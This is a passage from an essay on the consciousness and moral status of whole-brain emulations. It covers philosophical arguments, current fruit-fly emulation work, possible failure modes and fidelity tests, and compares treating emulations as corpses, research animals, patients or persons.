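This is perhaps the best argument the functionalists have, though it has two gaps. It assumes that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does. It also ends with a physical chip in place of every neuron, each acting directly on its neighbours, whereas a conventional computer running an emulation has a processor that reads numbers from memory and writes new ones. Someone could therefore accept the argument for the chips and still be unsure whether it extends to software running on such a computer.

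### Searle and the biological views

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument against functionalism of this kind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The people outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Following the rulebook amounts to running a program, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

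Critics suggested a program that simulated the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to an emulation. Searle replied by imagining the man in the room with a vast set of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to his instructions, and the right answers come out. Searle thinks nothing in the room understands Chinese even then, because the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the firing and leave out the brain's power to cause mental states.

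Functionalists usually answer that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands. Your individual neurons don't understand English either. Searle found this reply absurd, but our intuitions about a room containing billions of valves may be unreliable because it is so unlike anything we have encountered.

He also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us drenched. That is true, but a simulated calculator really does add, so the example helps only if we already know whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like addition.

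Proponents of more recent biological views try to identify what the simulation leaves out. Eric Mandelbaum, whom Chomanski quotes, suggests that consciousness might depend on how neurons pass information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model of whole neurons and their connections would be too coarse, and an emulation might need to include detail below the level of the cell.

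The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), questions whether computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He still thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or lifelike. In a 2026 essay, *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, he objects to the replacement argument on the grounds that some neurons fire partly to clear their own metabolic waste, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism too.

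In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) similarly argue that ordinary digital computing is the wrong kind of process for consciousness, though they don't claim that consciousness requires carbon. They argue that the brain's computation mixes discrete events with continuous change, that its limited energy supply shapes how it computes, and that its levels of organisation can't be cleanly separated. The last point matters especially for emulation, because Sandberg's list of empirical requirements includes "scale separation", roughly the assumption that a model can stop at some level and ignore the finer detail.

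A functionalist could reply that if metabolism affects how neurons fire, engineers can model the metabolism too. Seth could answer that modelled metabolism keeps nothing alive. The two sides would then agree about what the emulation would do but disagree about whether modelling a process is ever enough to produce what the process produces, and a more detailed model couldn't resolve that disagreement.

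The hardware may matter more than either side's slogans suggest. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. Neuromorphic computers, built from interconnected artificial neurons and synapses, are hard to classify as either. McKenzie and colleagues report that some people in the brain preservation field expect an emulation might need such hardware. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that hardware matters, since it ties consciousness to the hardware's physical causal structure rather than the program.

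If a view of this kind is right, engineers could run the same emulation on two machines and get the same conversation from both, even though only one machine was conscious.

It isn't clear what would settle whether an emulation is conscious. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, which fits Seth's view, but every one that can report its consciousness also has a brain organised much like ours, which fits functionalism. Gidney concludes that neither experiment nor philosophical argument can answer the question, which would leave an emulation's moral status unknown too. That may be too pessimistic, because research on humans could at least shift the odds, for example if anaesthetics turned out to abolish consciousness by disrupting some process that a digital model leaves out. We would still be drawing an inference from humans to a very different kind of thing.

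Kent presumes that non-conscious emulations have no ethical weight, and most of the theories above would imply the same, except Carruthers's and those that appeal to relationships. So an emulation's moral status depends almost entirely on whether it is conscious, whereas the literal argument made it depend on whether it is dead.

### Lim's argument about switching off a brain simulation

In *Brain simulation and personhood* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Lim applied the functionalist view to the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that began in 2013. The project planned a computing platform on which scientists could run detailed brain models and experiment on them. Lim worried that some of these models would be persons. If they were, experimenting on them would be wrong, and merely terminating one could amount to killing a person.

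The question had already come up at a conference reported by The McGill Daily, where the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked Henry Markram, the project's leading advocate, whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that became conscious. Markram answered that the rights of a future simulation were a topic for the ethics part of the project.

Lim's conclusion depends on several assumptions. The model must be accurate enough to reproduce the functional organisation of a human brain, and that organisation must be sufficient for a mind, as functionalism holds. Being a person must require only a mind of the right sort, not a human body. The termination must also be final, because a model with a saved state is only paused.

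The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, so the first assumption never came close to being true. According to The Ethics Blog (2014), Kathinka Evers and Yadin Dudai, who both worked on the project, asked whether anyone could simulate a whole human brain even in principle, since a brain constantly interacts with its body and surroundings. A model without a body or surroundings might have the right parts but never develop anything like a person's mental life. This worry is weaker for an emulation of an adult, whose brain had decades of this interaction before the scan, but the emulation would still need some kind of body to keep working normally.

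Lim's models also differ from emulations in that they needn't copy a particular person. Researchers could build one from data pooled from many brains. Such a model would have no source person whose death certificate could be a reason to call it dead, and if it were a person, it would be a new one.

*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) raises a very different objection. It proposes a speculative theory on which what you should expect to experience next depends on your own present state, not on which physical system is running you. If you simulate an isolated world containing an agent called Charlie and then shut it down, the pattern in your computer's memory is gone, but the theory implies that the probabilities of Charlie's next experiences barely change. On this view, the shutdown doesn't kill her, because the simulation showed her life as a film would and she wasn't living inside it.

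Few people would want to rely on this argument when deciding whether to press the button. The theory is unproven, and the argument covers only closed simulations, which receive nothing from outside, so it wouldn't apply to an emulation that talked to its family every evening.

Anyone who accepts Lim's assumptions also has to give up the literal argument, at least in the sense of "dead" that matters morally, because terminating the model can kill somebody only if somebody was alive in it.

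## How should early and imperfect emulations be treated?

The makers of an early emulation would have to decide what they may do to it before they knew whether it felt anything. It might say nothing or talk nonsense, and either could have several explanations. Nobody faces this decision about a human emulation yet, but researchers have begun to model smaller brains, and the faults in those models give some idea of what could go wrong.

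### How far emulation has come

The fruit fly is the most advanced case among animals that walk. Researchers have mapped the wiring of an adult fly's brain, and in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model with more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu co-authored, describes each modelled neuron as adding up its inputs and firing when the total is high enough. The team fitted only one number, the overall strength of a connection, and the model then got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. Most of these predictions were about feeding and grooming. But its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and the model leaves out most of the chemical signalling that makes a hungry fly behave differently from a fed one.

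In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder covered the work in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to Futurism, the co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", and the company hopes to emulate a mouse next and eventually a human.

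Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result. The walking comes from separate controllers that developers had trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers these controllers through a handful of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the team set the strength of each neuron's effect by hand. The model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

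*The digital sphinx*, a paper by Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington, shows how little the walking proves. The team connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. One reviewer replied that the result might still be meaningful, since worm circuits can produce rhythms and walking is rhythmic. The same reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that their model was wrong if they had used a fly's brain and not known the answer in advance. Anyone who builds a human emulation will face the same question.

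A human brain is much further off. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to see individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain. The first release of that data included only 104 fully checked cells out of roughly 16,000. Images of an entire brain would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes), and capturing them within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

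Computers can already run models roughly the size of a human brain. One team simulated 86 billion neurons with 47.8 trillion connections, but it estimated the connections from medical brain scans that can't show single neurons, so the model doesn't contain anybody's actual wiring. The simulation also ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by one of the 2025 report's authors, predicts that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and that emulating mice and humans would require enormous investment. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, much sooner than the median date of about 2125 in the survey of neuroscientists.

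### How an early emulation could fail

Perhaps the most likely fault is that the wiring is right but the neurons behave incorrectly, since engineers would have to estimate how easily each one fires. Activity would die out if the neurons were too hard to trigger, but if they fired too easily, it could spread through the whole model like an epileptic seizure. Some seizures abolish awareness and others leave the patient awake and frightened, so an unstable emulation might feel nothing or might suffer.

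Different errors in an emulation would have different effects. If memories depend on synapses, failing to trace some synapses could erase or distort memories. The emulation might talk fluently but fail to recognise its daughter, or remember a wedding that never happened. Leaving out chemical signals could make it unable to calm down after a fright, because a brain relies partly on those signals to move from one state to another.

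Even an accurate model needs usable input. An emulation with a faulty connection to its simulated body might be blind, deaf and unable to feel its limbs. It could still feel pain, as many amputees do in a limb they no longer have. A single wrong signal could cause distress. If the input for blood carbon dioxide stuck at a high value, a conscious emulation would presumably feel that it was suffocating, and without a working voice it couldn't tell anyone.

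Running slowly could also make a healthy emulation look unresponsive. Suppose an emulation runs a hundred times slower than a person, roughly the speed of the human-scale simulation. If an engineer asked it a five-second question at normal speed, the question would last a twentieth of a second for the emulation and sound like a click. Even if the engineer slowed the question down, the emulation's own five-second answer would take more than eight minutes, and by then someone expecting a prompt reply might have recorded that there was none.

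The equipment around the model can hide these faults. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that a body model with built-in walking routines can turn badly timed or even random signals into convincing steps. Hiding them could be more serious in a human emulation. If engineers used a language model to turn the emulation's attempts at speech into clear sentences, it could produce calm, polite answers while the emulation was in agony. The makers would need to examine the activity inside the emulation as well as its output.

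### Testing an emulation's fidelity

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose measuring an emulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it corresponds to the source person. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes uploading, and assume for the sake of argument that whole brain emulation will succeed.

Some of the tests would measure how often the modelled neurons fire, how regularly they fire, how closely groups of them synchronise, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose faults in the software. For example, a computer advances the model in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons may fire together when real ones wouldn't. Researchers can rerun the model with shorter steps and see whether the synchrony disappears.

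Other tests measure thinking and behaviour, and many are standard in psychology. In the N-back test, the subject watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, the subject sees a word such as "red" printed in green and has to name the ink colour. Linssen and Koene would add tests of motor skill, language, professional knowledge and personal memories. The aim is to match the source person rather than to score highly, so a faithful emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too.

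Linssen and Koene acknowledge that nobody has agreed which tests an emulation should take or what should count as passing. Researchers generally can't interpret patterns of neural firing. Becoming an emulation might also change someone's personality and goals, so a difference from the source person isn't always an error. For this reason, they suggest testing soon after the emulation first runs. They consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

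The tests are least useful for a silent emulation. It would fail every test of thinking and behaviour, but so would a conscious person who couldn't move. The network tests require something to compare the emulation with, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* predicts that complete single-neuron recordings of a human brain will never be possible. Researchers could use ordinary brain scans taken while the source person was alive, but a match would prove little, because the simulation of 86 billion neurons reproduced real scan signals with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex without having any particular person's wiring.

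A low fidelity score also wouldn't show that the emulation has no moral status. A poor copy of Anna might be a confused stranger with a few of her memories, and that stranger's pain would still matter.

### Patients who respond without moving

Doctors have some experience with people who may be conscious but do not respond. A patient with a severe brain injury may understand a request but be unable to move or speak in response. To test for this, doctors ask the patient to imagine doing something while a machine measures their brain activity. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* gives the example of asking someone to imagine playing tennis and then visiting their home. If the patient's brain activity changes in the same way as that of healthy volunteers following these instructions, the patient is probably following them too. Doctors call the condition of following instructions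 in brain activity but not in behavior cognitive motor dissociation.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024) was the first systematic study of the condition in a large group. Researchers at six centres examined 353 adults with brain injuries, at a median of 7.9 months after injury. Everyone had a bedside examination and at least one test with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or an EEG. About a third had both.

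| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands on fMRI or EEG | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that doctors could see | 241 | 60 | 25% |
| Visible | 112 | 43 | 38% |

A quarter of the patients who seemed unable to follow commands were following them. These patients tended to be younger, had lived longer with their injury and were more likely to have been injured by trauma. The researchers studied available patients, so the figure might be different for unresponsive patients in general. *Can she hear me?*, a later paper on what such patients may experience, therefore says "up to 1 in 4".

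The second row is at least as important for emulations. All 112 of these patients could follow commands at the bedside, but the scans and recordings detected this ability in only 43 of them (38 per cent). *Pandora's Box*, a journal note on the study, reports the same percentage. Patients may fall asleep, lose concentration or find the task too hard, and the equipment may miss a weak signal. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unaware.

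### What transfers to a silent emulation

The same test would in some ways be easier to run on an emulation. Engineers could ask it to imagine playing tennis and then read the activity of every neuron in the parts of the model that plan movement. They wouldn't have to detect a faint signal through a skull, and they could repeat the test from the same saved state until they were sure the result wasn't a fluke.

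A positive result would be strong evidence that the emulation had understood the request and acted on it, but weaker evidence of consciousness than the same result in a patient. Doctors can compare patients with volunteers who have the same kind of brain and can say what they experienced. No emulation could serve as such a comparison, because its report would raise the same doubt. Someone who thinks only living brains can be conscious could accept the result and conclude that the emulation follows commands without feeling anything.

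Engineers could conclude even less from a negative result than doctors can. The emulation might not have heard the question, or might have heard only a click. It might also be an infant-like mind that feels pain but has lost all language. This last problem also arises with patients, because the test detects only people who can understand and cooperate, and someone can suffer without being able to do either.

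The 25 per cent figure comes from living people who were conscious before their injuries, so it can't be used as the probability that a silent emulation is conscious. But the study does show that experienced doctors often saw no response in people who were following instructions. Engineers have much less experience with emulations than doctors have with patients, and no reason to expect to do better.

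### Sandberg's principle and Metzinger's warning

Sandberg regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them. Roughly, researchers should assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. If an experiment on a living mouse would require an anaesthetic, the same experiment on an emulated mouse requires an equivalent, perhaps switching off the modelled neurons that signal pain.

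The principle is less restrictive than it sounds, because it allows researchers to do to an emulated mouse whatever they may already do to a real one, and few countries have strict rules about experiments on flies. It does rule out exempting an emulation from those rules because it is software.

If we treat a confused or distressed human emulation as we would treat a human being in that condition, its makers owe it a duty of care. They would have to look for distress and relieve it, and they couldn't discard the emulation just because it disappointed them. They would arguably owe it more than a doctor owes an injured stranger, because they caused its condition.

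The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks such beings should not exist. In *Being No One* (2003), he compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental deficits for research. No ethics committee would approve that project. Early machines would also have deficits, might experience these as suffering, and would have nobody to speak for them. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

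One objection is that this much caution would block valuable research. A good emulation of a mouse could replace some experiments on living mice, and a human one might let doctors test treatments for brain diseases quickly and cheaply. If the emulations feel nothing, a ban would harm real animals and patients without protecting anyone.

This is a good objection to banning all work on brain models, but a much weaker one to Sandberg's principle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends, for purely scientific reasons, that researchers first learn which biological details matter by working on worms, fish larvae and flies. Mistakes in a worm model are also less likely to hurt anyone, so for now the best order of work for science is also the cautious one. Scientific progress and caution may conflict once researchers reach the mouse, and they surely will with the first human attempts, because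 some person has to be emulated first and that emulation is likely to be flawed.

The source person's consent doesn't fully solve this problem. A dying volunteer can accept a risk to their own future, but if the emulation is a new person, the volunteer has accepted the risk on that person's behalf.

### A small probability and many runs

Researchers rarely run a model only once, and the number of runs can change what they should do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

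A laboratory plans to run a partial human emulation 10,000 times, with different settings each time. Each run lasts one hour of the emulation's own time. The researchers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a model of this kind is sentient. If it is, they expect one run in ten to go wrong and cause an hour of severe distress. For $5,000 they could add software that stops a run when it detects signs of distress, and they expect this to prevent 80 per cent of the suffering.

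1. If the model is sentient, 10,000 runs would cause 1,000 hours of distress.
2. There is a 1 per cent chance that it is sentient, so the expected amount is 10 hours.
3. The software would prevent 80 per cent of this, or 8 expected hours.
4. It costs $5,000, which works out at $625 for each expected hour prevented.

Many people would pay $625 to spare a stranger an hour of severe distress, so the laboratory should probably buy the software. If it planned only one run, with the same chance that the model is sentient, the expected distress would be 3.6 seconds, and the software would cost more than $6 million per expected hour prevented.

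The expected figure of 10 hours could mislead the laboratory, though. All the runs use the same kind of model, so probably either all of them can suffer or none can. The laboratory then faces a 99 per cent chance of causing no distress and a 1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 hours of it. Someone who is especially worried about disasters might therefore want more protection than the average suggests.

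The result also depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If the chance of sentience were one in 10,000, each expected hour prevented would cost $62,500. A critic could add that this method can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines enough runs. That is a reason not to rely on the calculation alone when deciding whether a project goes ahead, and the calculation would also need to include the benefits of the research. It is a weaker reason to skip a cheap precaution. The laboratory could also try to learn as much from 2,000 runs, which would cut the expected distress to 2 hours and save money.

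### Corpse, research animal, patient or person

The laboratory's duties would depend on which existing rules it borrowed. Nobody has adopted rules for human emulations, so the table is based on a simplified account of how people usually treat corpses, research animals, unresponsive patients and competent adults.

| The emulation is treated as | Who decides | What researchers may do | What happens if it seems distressed | What happens when the project ends |
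|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corpse | The source person in advance, or the family | Any experiment the consent covers | Nothing | They delete it |
| A research animal | An ethics committee | Experiments whose benefits justify the harm | They relieve the distress or end the run | They usually delete it |
| An unresponsive patient | A guardian | Tests and repairs that may help it, and low-risk research | They relieve the distress, or pause it | They keep the saved state |
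| A person | The emulation | Whatever it agrees to | They do what it asks | It chooses |

The literal argument supports treating the emulation as a corpse. This policy requires the fewest resources and would be harmless if the emulation felt nothing. But unlike the other policies, which require somebody to check for signs of feeling, it gives nobody a reason to look, so a mistake could continue through all 10,000 runs without anyone discovering it.

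The rules for animal research require researchers to justify the number of animals they use and to reduce the pain they cause. Applying these rules to emulated animals would be a big improvement, and they may also suit models of a small part of a human brain. They suit a whole human emulation badly because they protect much less against death than against suffering. Laboratories routinely kill animals at the end of an experiment, sometimes to spare them further pain. Doing the same with a human emulation would mean deleting somebody who might have recovered after a repair.

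Treating every early emulation as a person would avoid that mistake, but the rights of a competent adult are of little use to someone who can't communicate. Engineers who waited for a silent emulation's consent could never repair the fault that kept it silent. Doctors don't wait for consent from an unconscious patient who needs an operation.

The rules for unresponsive patients fit a silent or confused human emulation best, because they were developed for people who may be conscious but unable to say so. A guardian could consult the source person's earlier wishes, as families consult a patient's advance instructions. The source person might, for example, have asked engineers to stop any version that seemed to be in pain. If the emulation is a different person, the guardian would have to give those wishes less weight and think more about what is good for the emulation itself.

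Engineers can pause an emulation and save its state, which doctors can't do with a patient. Pausing would stop any distress at once and leave a later repair possible, so it would be a sensible default. But a paused emulation could easily be forgotten, because a file on a disk needs almost none of the daily care that a hospital patient does. The guardian should therefore have to review the case at fixed dates and check whether a repair has become possible.

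The other difference is that the organisation caring for the emulation may also have caused its injuries. Linssen and Koene want clear rules on liability for defects that arise during scanning, and for harm from running an emulation for a long time at low fidelity. Such rules would encourage companies to be careful, but they might also tempt a company to delete a damaged emulation, because the emulation would be the main evidence against the company. The guardian should therefore be independent of the company and have the power to prevent deletion.

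An emulation that began to answer questions consistently would have a growing claim to make its own decisions, as a recovering patient does. The hardest decision might be whether to go on existing. Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulation that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. If the emulation were confused, nobody could be sure it understood the request. The operator could pause it immediately, keep the backups, and try to repair the cause of the pain before asking whether it still wanted to end its existence.
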